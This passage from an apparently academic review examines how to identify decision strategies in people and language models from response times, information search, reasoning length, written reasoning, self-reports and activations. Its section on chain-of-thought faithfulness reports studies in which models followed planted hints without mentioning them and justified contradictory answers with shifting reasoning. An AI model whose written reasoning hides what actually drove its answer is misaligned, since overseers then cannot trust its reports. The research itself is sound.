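The predictions tᵢ come from counting mental steps. For take-the-best, looking up an attribute for both options and comparing the two values takes three steps, and choosing takes one more. If the first attribute decides, the total is 4. If the first two tie and the third decides, it is 10. Glöckner used five types of item on which the first attribute decides and one on which the third does, so the average is 5 steps. Subtracting this average and dividing by the range (10 − 4 = 6) gives −.167 for the five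 quick types and .833 for the slow one.

Because these predictions always span 1, R is the difference in log time between the slowest and fastest items. If someone takes 3 seconds on the fastest items and 6 seconds on the slowest, R is ln(6/3), or about 0.69.

The weighted additive rule and equal weighting use every attribute on every item, so they predict the same response time for every item. In the network model, attributes and options reinforce or inhibit one another until the network settles. This model predicts the longest times when the most valid attribute opposes the other three, because the network then needs the most rounds to settle, and the shortest times when only the least valid attribute disagrees with the rest.

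Take-the-best predicts higher confidence ratings when the attribute that decides the choice is more valid, while the two additive rules predict higher ratings when one option has a larger lead. Take-the-best and the network model have seven free parameters, the additive rules have six because they do not need R for response times, and random choice has four. The method uses BIC to correct for these differences in the number of parameters.

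Glöckner tested the method on simulated choosers who answered 60 items. The table shows how often the method identified the right strategy when choosers made errors on 25% of their choices. The table combines the weighted additive rule and the network model because they predict the same choices.

| True strategy | Choices alone | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 93% | 96% |
| Equal weighting | 79% | 94% |
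| Weighted additive rule or network model | 88% | 96% |
| Random choice | 61% | 83% |

The additional measures improved classification most for random choosers. Classifying by choices alone mislabeled 30% of them as using equal weighting, which predicts a guess on four of the six item types. Adding the other measures reduced this to 15%.

Response times and confidence can also separate strategies that always predict the same choices, if the predicted differences are large enough. With 10 items per type, the method distinguished the network model from the weighted additive rule acceptably when response times for the fastest and slowest types differed by at least one standard deviation. When the differences were smaller, it mislabeled most choosers who used the network model as weighted additive, because that rule predicts no differences in time. With 20 items per type, a difference of three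 quarters of a standard deviation was enough.

Glöckner generated the times and confidence ratings from the candidate strategies' predictions, so these simulations show what the method can do when those predictions are right. With real people, the gain depends on whether take-the-best takes longer for each extra attribute and whether adding takes the same time on every item.

### Response times in people

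Response times from five earlier experiments with the kind of murder case that Platzer and Bröder used support the prediction about take-the-best. In those experiments, 415 people judged the suspects from memory, so researchers could not observe their search directly. Researchers classified these people from their choices alone and then examined their response times. The 198 people whose choices fitted take-the-best took about 1.3 seconds longer for each additional attribute they had to recall before finding a difference between the suspects. The increase was 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for those classified as weighted additive, tallying or guessing.

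In a regression that included both the position of the first difference between suspects and their overall similarity, the take-the-best group's response times depended more on the position. Similarity was a possible alternative explanation because suspects who match on the most valid attributes also tend to be more alike overall, which may make them harder to compare.

In a sixth experiment, people learned the attributes in an order that differed from their order of validity. Five people's choices fitted a rule of checking attributes in the order they were learned, and their response times increased in that order too. The classification had not used response times, so this match supports it, although five people is a small group.

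Pachur included response times in the classification itself. In his first experiment, 80 people repeatedly chose the more valuable of two diamonds, which had either four or eight attributes. In his Bayesian model, a person using take-the-best must be slower when the first attribute that differs between the diamonds comes later, and a person using a compensatory strategy has the same average time on every type of item.

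With four attributes, the model classified 35 of 40 people as using a compensatory strategy. With eight attributes and a different pair of symbols for each attribute, it classified 12 of 20 as using take-the-best and 7 as using a compensatory strategy. Those who still used a compensatory strategy with eight attributes had a median execution error rate of 19%, compared with 8% for the four-attribute group.

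Pachur also tested a prediction that was not built into the model. On his items, take-the-best requires checking an average of 1.7 attributes when there are four and 2 when there are eight, so its users should take about as long in both conditions. They did, although the four-attribute comparison included only five take-the-best users. Users of compensatory strategies took more than three times as long with eight attributes as with four.

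Adding response times to the choice data hardly changed the labels. Pachur also mentions several studies in which people classified as using take-the-best had response times and confidence that varied with attributes the strategy ignores. Their choices may fit the strategy even though they do not stop searching at the first attribute on which the options differ.

### Hiding values from a language model

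A researcher can give a language model something like Mouselab through tool calls, which are requests that the model writes and other software carries out. The prompt shows a table of question marks, and the model requests one cell at a time. The software adds the cell's value to the conversation, and the model requests another or makes its choice. The researcher can then compute the measures above from the log of requests alone.

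This could make the protocol described earlier more informative. Its four experts have validities of .90, .88, .65 and .60, which correspond to weights of 2.20, 1.99, 0.62 and 0.41. The next table assumes that a model opens the experts' recommendations for both products in order of validity, starting with the highest, and stops once the remaining ones cannot affect its decision.

| Item type | Experts for X | Experts for Y | Take-the-best | Weighted additive | Tallying |
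|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 2 cells | 6 cells | 8 cells |
| 2 | 1 | 2, 3 | 2 cells | 6 cells | 8 cells |
| 3 | 1 | 3, 4 | 2 cells | 4 cells | 8 cells |
| 4 | 2 | 3, 4 | 4 cells | 4 cells | 8 cells |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 cells | 4 cells | 8 cells |
| 6 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2 cells | 4 cells | 8 cells |

Take-the-best and the weighted additive rule choose the same product on types 3 to 6, so choices alone cannot distinguish them there. On types 3, 5 and 6, we can still distinguish them by counting the cells a model inspects. A model that regularly stopped after two cells on those types could not be using the weighted additive rule with these weights.

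If opening cells is free, however, a model may open all eight whichever rule it then applies. Charging for each cell discourages this but also gives a model using an additive rule a reason to stop early. Running the experiment at several prices would help, because stopping after two cells is much better evidence for take-the-best when cells are free than when they are expensive.

The products should also be fictitious, since a model may recall a real product's price without opening the cell. *SearchAtlas* (2026), a study of models that search for information to answer questions, found that the models sometimes relied on prior knowledge that nothing in their search supported. Its method uses the search log to reconstruct how an answer depends on the search, but it cannot detect influences inside the model that leave no trace in the log.

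Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment shows how a task's design can limit what can be learned from search. Six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose between a safe option and a gamble in scenarios such as a disease outbreak or a wildfire. Before choosing, a model could open up to two, three or four of seven information cards, with titles such as "Cost" and "Worst case". The models opened nearly every card they could, an average of 3.98 to 4.00 when the limit was four. The 198 students in the study could also open up to four, but they opened four in only 44% of their decisions and one or none in 41%.

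The models had to name all their cards before reading any, while the students opened theirs one by one. A model therefore could not stop searching once a card settled the choice, as take-the-best does. Every card also described both options, so no search could be option-wise, and the search index would be meaningless.

The results illustrate that search may reveal little about the choice that follows. With a limit of four cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini both opened about four, nearly always including "Worst case". When the scenario described the outcomes as losses, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option 96% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 34% of the time.

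### The hidden-basket game

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had models play a game that Callaway and colleagues had designed for people, in which the player can reveal the cells of a table one at a time. In one example, the player chooses among five baskets that contain five kinds of prizes, worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. The table hides how many prizes of each kind a basket contains. The player receives the total value of the prizes in the chosen basket, minus 2 points for each number revealed.

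The baskets are the options, the kinds of prizes are the attributes, and the points are the weights. The best basket is defined as the one with the highest weighted sum. Revealing all 25 cells to find it uses 50 points, while revealing only the 17-point prizes uses 10. A player who wants the highest weighted sum can therefore do well by looking mainly at one attribute, so a short search in this game is weak evidence for a noncompensatory strategy.

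The study tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It compared how many cells the models and people revealed, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 80% of people revealed five cells or fewer, but a model did so in only 10% of its games, D would be at least .70.

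In games of this type, D was .71 to .76 for the three GPT models, .37 for o3-Mini, .42 for the Gemini models and .39 to .53 for the Claude models. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose without revealing anything. GPT-4o Mini revealed many cells, often in multiples of five, which suggests it was opening whole rows or columns. These opposite habits lowered earnings by similar amounts. GPT-3.5 Turbo earned 146.5 points per game and GPT-4o Mini 143.0, compared with 160.9 for people and 150 for choosing at random. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned about 163.

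The same model could search very differently in another version of the game. Claude 3 Haiku's distance from people was only .19 when the game sometimes suggested a basket, but .98 when it sometimes made one kind of prize cheaper to reveal. Cherep and colleagues measured both distances in rounds without the suggestion or discount, but the rounds in the two versions also differed in the number of prizes and the cost of revealing a cell. In the version with suggestions, showing the models 12 games played by people reduced the distance to between .16 and .34 for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o3-Mini.

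Players were also more likely to look first at information that cost less. Reducing the cost of looking up one kind of prize from 3 points to 1 raised the share of people who started with that prize from 58% to 81%. With the discount, Gemini 1.5 Pro started there 98% of the time. Because the game picked the discounted prize at random, the first cell a player opened was not a reliable sign of which attribute mattered most to that player.

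Cherep and colleagues did not classify decision strategies. Their distance measure, D, compares only how many cells players revealed, so two players could have a distance of 0 even if one searched by basket and the other by prize. Researchers could learn more about players' strategies from the game if they calculated a search index from the logs and compared each choice with what the player had seen.

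These models are also several generations old. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that more reasoning made the strongest models less sensitive to nudges such as a default option. A game with a default took 1 to 12 steps, and GPT-5 wrote roughly 200 to 500 reasoning tokens per step even at a low effort setting. Such data record a model's search and may also measure its effort. But more reasoning does not necessarily mean that a model is weighing more attributes. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost about three times as much to run when the game offered a default, perhaps because it had to evaluate the offer.

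### Reasoning tokens as a measure of effort

In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues compared human response times with the length of the reasoning that models write before answering, mainly using DeepSeek-R1. In seven kinds of task, including arithmetic and logic, the model wrote more on problems that took people longer, with correlations from .34 to .89.

In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, Arthur (2026) extended this to everyday explanations. Each of 160 items gave the beginning and end of a short story and asked which of two events better explained what had happened in between. Seven reasoning models answered all the items, and 120 people answered 40 each, or about 30 people per item. After Arthur controlled for item length, because longer items take longer to read, the correlations between models' token counts and people's response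 times ranged from .23 for Qwen3-32B to .55 for GPT-OSS-120B.

One run per item gives a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged 25 runs at temperature 1, the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B rose from .41 to .55. The estimates for three models stabilized after 8 to 19 runs. But DeepSeek V3, which is not a reasoning model and wrote out its steps only because it was prompted to, also had a correlation of .20, not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's .33.

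*Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty* (Davidson, 2026) comes closest to testing a prediction of take-the-best. Davidson showed 1,854 people pairs of fictitious social media posts and asked which post in each pair was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. The posts varied in the slur they contained, if any, and in other attributes such as topic, replies and number of likes. Six reasoning models then judged the same pairs.

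Davidson expected the slurs to provide a shortcut. A chooser can ignore the other attributes if one post contains a much more offensive slur, but has to consider them if both contain the same slur. When the slurs were the same, people took 31% longer and the models wrote more tokens, from 51% more for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 306% more for Qwen 3.5 9B.

Take-the-best predicts slower decisions when two posts share a slur, but so does any strategy that takes longer on close decisions. When both posts have the slur, the most important attribute favors neither, so the overall difference between them is usually smaller. The network model and Lee and Cummins' evidence accumulation model would both take longer in that case.

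Pairs with different but similarly offensive slurs distinguish these explanations better. Under strict take-the-best, the first attribute should decide these pairs just as quickly as pairs in which only one post contains a slur. Yet Grok 4 wrote more than ten times as many tokens when one post had a homophobic slur and the other a racist one as when one post was racist and the other had no slur, and people took 26% longer. This counts against strict take-the-best, but a lexicographic semiorder, which treats small differences as ties, could still explain it.

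For five of the six models, the token counts also fell into two clusters, one short and one long, while people's response times did not. The two clusters could reflect a switch between a quick strategy and a slow one or, as Davidson points out, a single process applied to a mixture of easy and hard pairs.

Models' average token counts and people's average response times had correlations of .85 to .93 across combinations of slurs, but the correlations for single decisions were only .15 to .19. Even a perfect correlation would not identify a strategy, since people might check more attributes on the same items where a model has trouble adding them up. Davidson aims only to show that people and models devote more effort to the same decisions, whatever their internal processes.

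### Why token counts do not yet test time predictions

Researchers could easily apply Glöckner's method to language models by replacing log response times with log token counts. But its time predictions come from counting mental steps, and nobody has established how many tokens a step takes. A model may restate the whole table before deciding by one attribute, or compare several attributes inside the network without writing about them. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) describes token count as a coarse proxy for the amount of computation, and suggests that the depth of processing for each token might be a better one.

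Training also affects response length. A model that learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions may write more whenever a problem looks hard. Davidson replies that many models also learn by trial and error, with rewards for correct answers, and that his pairs of posts do not resemble the problems used in that training. He accepts that models may still have learned to write more about ambiguous comparisons in general.

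Users can also change the length of answers through the reasoning effort setting that providers offer. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, reports that raising this setting from 25 to 100 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash increased its average answer on a mathematics competition from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. If a higher setting doubled the length of every answer, it would add 0.69 to every log token count, which would raise the average μ by the same amount and leave R unchanged. If it lengthened only the answers to hard items, R would increase even though the strategy had not changed. Researchers therefore have to keep the setting fixed.

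Confidence is also hard to measure alongside reasoning length. When a model answers immediately, the probability of the chosen letter can serve as a confidence rating, but there are no reasoning tokens to count. When it reasons first, that probability is usually close to 1 by the time the model writes the letter. A researcher could instead use the share of repeated runs that reach the same choice, but the method already uses this data to estimate execution errors, so it would not be an independent measure.

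The most important gap is that no published experiment appears to have varied how many attributes take-the-best must check while keeping the decision equally close. Prompts that state validities make this possible, as in the following pair of items. In each, the expert with a validity of .80 recommends only one of the two products, and the other three experts recommend both or neither.

| Validities of the four experts | Experts take-the-best checks | Steps for take-the-best | Lead in log-odds |
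|---|---|---|---|
| .80, .75, .70, .65 | 1 | 4 | 1.39 |
| .95, .90, .80, .65 | 3 | 10 | 1.39 |

Take-the-best predicts more work on the second item than on the first. A weighted additive chooser that uses every recommendation does the same work on both, and the leading option's margin is the same. One that stops once the result is certain still has to check three experts on each item. Under tallying, the leading option is also ahead by one recommendation in both.

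The researcher would need many such pairs, with the experts listed in random order and each prompt run perhaps 20 times. Longer reasoning on the second kind of item would then support take-the-best. Reasoning of equal length on both kinds would be harder to interpret, because a model that always describes all four experts before choosing would produce it under any strategy.

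## Written reasoning and self-reports as evidence

The content of a model's reasoning may reveal more about its strategy than the number of tokens does. A model might write that one product is cheaper and stop there, or it might add up points for each product. Psychologists collect similar evidence by asking people to think aloud while choosing or to explain their choices afterward, and they have argued for decades about how far to trust it.

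### What people can report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report whatever is in their short-term memory. Someone who thinks aloud while comparing two apartments says "this one is cheaper" because they are attending to the rents at that moment. Saying these thoughts aloud may slow people down, but it should not change how they decide. In one experiment they describe, 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as 20 who worked silently, but took about 50% longer.

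Asking people for reasons can make them look for information they would otherwise have ignored, which can change the decision. A general question after many trials, such as "How did you do these tasks?", may lead people to infer what they probably did instead of remembering it. Research has found that even thinking aloud can change people's accuracy, including in choices between gambles, so researchers need a silent group for comparison.

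Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, were much more skeptical of self-reports. They asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people name causes that seem plausible, and are right only when the true cause happens to be plausible. Ericsson and Simon replied that people report inaccurately when asked about things they never attended to. On either view, shoppers who compare prices will probably mention price, but shoppers influenced by position will not mention it.

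Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested how well people can report their weights and their strategy. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes or two movies with nine attributes, then rated how much each attribute had mattered. They also read descriptions of three heuristics and indicated how well each one described their choices: deciding by a single attribute, giving the same weight to every attribute that counts, and noting only which option is better on each attribute. Combining the last two amounts to tallying, and using none of the three is the weighted additive rule. Morris and colleagues fitted all six combinations to each person's choices and compared the best-fitting one with the person's report.

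| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | .80 | .86 | .57 |
| Same, without people who used one attribute | .75 | .82 | .52 |
| People who reported the whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People knew their weights better than their strategies. Morris and colleagues compare the last row with a chance level of one in six, which is a low baseline because the weighted additive rule fitted about 40% of participants best. Reporting that rule every time would have been about as accurate as the participants' actual reports. Two other results are better evidence that people know something about their strategies. Participants who used a heuristic were about twice as likely to report it as those who did not. Choosers were 24% to 35% more likely to identify their own full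 strategy than were observers, who saw all the choosers' choices and earned money for accuracy.

Self-reports can distinguish strategies in other tasks too. *Determining social mechanisms for sequential decision-making* (2025) found that, in a virtual route-choice experiment, people who reported following the majority did so 78% of the time, compared with 49% for everyone else.

The true accuracy may be higher than the table suggests, because a correct report counts as wrong whenever the fitted strategy is wrong. However, the homes in each pair differed on every attribute, so someone using take-the-best would always have decided by the first one. The experiment therefore could not test whether people can report what they do when two homes tie on that attribute.

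### Coding a model's reasoning

A chain of thought resembles a think-aloud record, and researchers can code it similarly. The table lists what they could look for when a prompt gives several attributes and their validities.

| Strategy | Attributes in the text | Calculation | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | up to the first difference | none | one attribute |
| Tallying | all | a count for each option | more advantages |
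| Weighted additive rule | all, or enough to settle the result | weighted sums | higher total |

Models often restate the whole prompt before deciding, so mentioning an attribute is weak evidence of using it. A sentence such as "weighing everything, X is better" is also weak evidence for the weighted additive rule, because it contains no weights. Ericsson and Simon argue similarly that someone who claims to have used subgoals in solving a problem may be guessing, but someone who names specific subgoals that fit their other behavior probably used them. The equivalent in a chain of thought is a correct intermediate result, such as a total of 2.64 for option B.

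The coders should not know which option the model chose, and at least two should code the same texts. This matters even if the coders are language models. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison of three automated ways to judge whether reasoning acknowledged a hint. Their estimates for the same 10,276 cases differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

Asking for reasoning can also change the strategy. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), an experiment on whether models can randomize their choices, used one instruction to reply with only a letter and another to think through the decision step by step. A researcher could give the same diagnostic items with each instruction and classify the two sets of choices separately. If the one-letter answers fit take-the-best and the reasoned answers fit the weighted additive rule, the written reasoning may accurately describe how the model made the reasoned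 choices but not how it made the one-letter choices.

The prompt should ask for the reasoning before the answer, because reasoning that a model writes after its answer cannot have caused that answer.

### What the reasoning leaves out

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. Many people assume that chains of thought are faithful. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chains of thought also treat them as a way to interpret the model.

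The usual test of written reasoning is to ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint toward a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, its reasoning should mention the hint. Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a detailed explanation is not necessarily more complete.

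Young used the same kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models and found rates between 39.7% and 89.9%. About 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Researchers should therefore code the reasoning itself, although many providers now show only a summary.

*Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* extended the test to thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and several GPT-5.6 models. All still followed some incorrect hints. They acknowledged incorrect hints more often than correct ones, by a median of 34 percentage points, or 19 points when questions they could sometimes answer without a hint were excluded. If attributes work like hints, a model may be more likely to omit an attribute that agrees with the rest of its reasoning. Items on which the attributes conflict would then be more informative.

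The same experiment did not reproduce the original results for DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.8, which judged most of the texts, rated R1 as far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported. An older judge, Claude 3 Opus, gave a result close to theirs on the same transcripts. The 39% figure may therefore depend partly on which model judged the texts.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that omitting a hint may make reasoning incomplete without making it unfaithful. They sampled many chains for each question to see whether any would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B and the professor hint, at least one chain in 16 did so in close to 90% of cases. Most chains could still omit the hint, since a 13% chance of a mention in each chain would be enough for at least one in 16 to mention it about 90% of the time. For hints hidden in metadata or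 in marks beside the answers, sampling more chains hardly made a mention more likely.

Incomplete reasoning is as much of a problem for classifying strategies as unfaithful reasoning is. A model that discusses only price appears to use take-the-best, even if reviews also influenced its choice.

A second objection concerns hints that a model can use without writing anything down. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes an experiment with math problems that models could not solve on their own. The prompts included clues to the answers, and some clues took several written steps to decipher. Of the 21,272 runs with such clues, only three plausibly had chains of thought that neither showed these steps nor mentioned the clue. METR had prompted the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues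 more often.

Choices between two products with four yes/no attributes are usually much easier than this. A model can often answer with a single letter, so METR's result does not guarantee that its written reasoning will show how it chose. A researcher could use more attributes and awkward decimal weights until the model can no longer apply the weighted additive rule without writing out the sums. Those sums would then be more likely to determine its choices.

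### Editing the reasoning

A more direct test is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased sentences. According to Young, they found that the text's influence on the answer varied substantially between tasks. Zaman and Srivastava took chains that had failed the hint test and replaced each one entirely with three dots. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

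The same method can test a written strategy. In item 1 of the earlier example, a chain that follows the weighted additive rule might give totals of 2.20 for A and 2.64 for B. The researcher changes B's total to 2.04 and lets the model finish. If the model picks A, the written total influenced its choice. If it still picks B, it may have noticed the error, or the total may not have affected its choice. Changing B's total to 2.84 instead provides a control, because B still has the higher total.

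Cutting the model's written reasoning after each attribute can show when it settles on an answer. In the same item, A leads by 2.20 after the first attribute but trails by 0.44 after the last. A model that adds up the attributes as it writes should favor A at first and B at the end, whereas one that follows take-the-best should favor A throughout. However, the prompt still shows every attribute, so a model may work out the final answer even when its reasoning is cut short. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a related method in which the model rewrites its reasoning from different points. Comparing the resulting answers shows which sentences affect the answer.

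The written reasoning may still be correct if none of these edits changes the answer, because the network may apply the same rule internally. It may also be incomplete even if editing it does change the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint could influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For example, a model choosing between headphones might write about one pair's good reviews because that pair was listed first, then choose the pair because of what it wrote. Editing the sentence about reviews would change the choice, even though position was the original cause.

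To separate a prompt's direct influence on the choice from its influence through the written reasoning, the researcher can take two prompts and combine each with the reasoning that the model wrote for the other. Suppose the probability of choosing A is .95 with the original prompt and reasoning. If it falls to .85 when only the prompt changes, and to .20 when only the reasoning changes, most of the prompt's influence passes through the reasoning.

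Swapping the order of the products is a simpler check. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same answer to contradictory questions and justify it with different reasoning each time, even when the questions are ordinary ones without planted hints. A model might choose the first product in both orders, citing price the first time and reviews the second. Position would then explain its choices better than the switch between attributes that coding its reasoning would suggest.

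### Asking models for their weights

A researcher can ask for a self-report in a separate conversation, so the question cannot affect the choice. Checking the report's accuracy is harder. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models to have preferences with known weights.

Plunkett and colleagues invented tasks for 100 characters, each of whom chose between products of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. The products had five numerical attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. Every character picked the option with the higher weighted sum. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without showing the models the weights.

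The researchers then gave the models 50 new choices for each character and used logistic regression to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and report how heavily they weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. They asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers.

| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
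|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with the characters' true weights | .84 | .87 |
| Learned weights with reports from the original models | .10 | −.01 |
| Learned weights with reports from the fine-tuned models | .54 | .50 |
| Same, after training on reports | .74 | .75 |

The original models' reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights, so common sense about condos cannot explain the fine-tuned models' accuracy. The fine-tuned models also could not infer the weights from their own choices, because they did not see those choices when reporting.

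Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on correct reports of their weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether this training helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models relied on preferences they already had. The correlation between reported and estimated weights rose from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o mini. The training therefore did more than teach the models to recite particular weights.

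However, these correlations do not show how accurately the models report the sizes of their weights. If weights are spread evenly between −100 and 100, a model that reports only whether more of each attribute is good or bad, as 100 or −100, achieves a correlation of .87. It still reaches .75 if it gets about 7% of the directions wrong. The directions are enough for tallying, but the weighted additive rule also requires the sizes. Comparing the absolute values of the reported and learned weights would show whether the models report the sizes accurately too.

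*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes this as the most carefully controlled positive result on self-reports. But it points out, as Plunkett and colleagues do, that the model may have stored a fact about each character's preferences during fine-tuning and may be recalling that fact without monitoring its decision. A stored fact can still help predict choices, but it may be wrong when a prompt changes the strategy. A researcher could test this by adding "price matters most" to both the choice and the report prompts and checking whether the reported weights change along with the learned weights.

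The experiment tests whether models can report their weights, but not whether they can report their strategies. Every character used a weighted sum, and the question asked only for weights. A model that had learned take-the-best would have to answer in the same format, so it could report steeply falling weights such as 80, 40, 20, 10 and 5, and a regression on its choices might produce a similar pattern. Other studies have examined broader tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites one in which models trained on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, but this preference doesn't specify how a model combines attributes.

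No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with another rule. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), which applies the design to Qwen3 models and examines their activations, also gives each character five weights. A test of strategy reports could assign take-the-best, tallying and the weighted additive rule to a third of the characters each. The products would have yes/no attributes, and the training choices would include many diagnostic items. After using new choices to confirm that the model had learned the rules, the researcher would ask it which of three descriptions fits each character, much as Morris and colleagues asked people.

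The original model's accuracy would show how many correct answers come from guessing based on the type of product. A second model, given only the choices, would stand in for the human observers. If the fine-tuned model's reports were no more accurate than the second model's answers, they would add little to a classification based on choices.

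## What each strategy predicts inside the network

A strategy can fit a model's choices, and even the reasons it writes, without being what the network computes. Researchers can check this by examining the activations, the numbers a network computes in its layers while it processes a prompt. To confirm a strategy, they have to find its intermediate quantities in the activations and show that those quantities drive the choice. Researchers outside the company that made the model can do this only if the model's weights are public.

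| Strategy | Intermediate quantity | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive rule | a running weighted sum | the option with the higher final sum wins |
| Take-the-best | a signal that the top attribute already separates the options | the signal blocks all lesser attributes |
| Tallying | a count of each option's advantages | the option with the higher count wins |

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give three criteria for when part of a system represents something. The part must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the thing. The last criterion can be used to test for take-the-best. Suppose a network sometimes fails to register that only option A has attribute 1. The signal that blocks attribute 2 should then be off, and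 the model should choose by attribute 2. If mistakes in the signal predicted mistakes in the choice, that would be good evidence that the network uses the signal.

### Why an encoded attribute proves little

A person using take-the-best can skip the lower-ranked attributes, but a language model processes all of them. Nearly all language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for every token and update the vectors for the whole prompt in parallel, one layer at a time. The early layers therefore process a product's battery life even when price alone determines the choice. Take-the-best predicts only that battery life has no effect on the choice when price separates the options, so finding battery life in the activations does not refute it.

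Researchers usually look for such information with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict something from the activations. A linear probe for whether an option has attribute 3, for example, calculates

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(u·h + b)))

where h is the vector of activations at one layer and token, and training sets the vector u and the number b. If the probe predicts the attribute correctly on new prompts, the activations contain that information.

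Probes are much less useful for telling strategies apart. Suppose the activations linearly encode each difference dᵢ from the regression described earlier (1 if only option A has attribute i, −1 if only B does, 0 otherwise), so that dᵢ = uᵢ·h. Then

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ = (w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃ + w₄u₄)·h

If a network only stores the four attributes, a linear probe can still recover their weighted sum for any weights, even if the network never computes that sum. The same probe recovers tallying's count when the weights are equal, and it predicts every choice that take-the-best makes when the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. The network would therefore pass a probe test for all three strategies.

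The blocking signal is on when exactly one of the options has attribute 1. No weighted sum of the two options' values can express this, so a linear probe that finds the signal suggests that the network has computed it. But the network could compute the signal without using it.

### Swapping one quantity between prompts

An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses a quantity. The researcher replaces part of the activations from one prompt, called the base, with the corresponding part from another, called the source:

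1. Write the strategy as a series of steps, and choose one intermediate quantity.
2. Choose where in the network that quantity might be, such as one direction in the activations at a particular layer and token.
3. Run the model on the source prompt and save the value at that location.
4. Run the model on the base prompt, insert the saved value, and let the remaining layers produce an answer.
5. Make the same replacement in the strategy, and work out which answer it gives.
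6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, and count how often the two answers match.

If the location is a direction q of length 1, inserting the source's value changes the base's activations to

h′ = h(base) + (q·h(source) − q·h(base)) q

Everything at right angles to q stays the same. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = number of swaps after which the network gives the strategy's answer / number of swaps

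If all of a strategy's quantities pass this test perfectly, the strategy is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that correctly predicts what happens both normally and when someone intervenes.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study the inside of networks, illustrates the idea with addition. The base prompt is 17 + 25, where the model has to carry a one, and the source is 30 + 47, where it carries nothing. If the swap replaces only the carried digit, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. That result is particularly informative because neither prompt would produce it alone. An answer of 77 would suggest that the swap had copied the source's whole answer.

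Researchers rarely know where to look, so they often use distributed alignment search, which adjusts one or more directions until the swaps have the predicted effects as often as possible. Because the directions are fitted to produce these effects, the accuracy that matters is on pairs of prompts not used in training.

### The test on item 1

In item 1 of the earlier example, only option A has attribute 1, and only option B has attributes 2, 3 and 4. The four attributes have weights 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. Two other prompts can serve as sources. Only A has attribute 2 in prompt P, and only B has attribute 1 in prompt Q. The options match on everything else in both prompts. All three strategies pick A in prompt P and B in prompt Q.

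| Strategy | Quantity swapped | Item 1 unchanged | With P's value | With Q's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | whether attribute 1 separates the options | A | B | A |
| Weighted additive rule | subtotal for attributes 2 to 4 | B | A | A |
| Tallying | count for attributes 2 to 4 | B | A | A |

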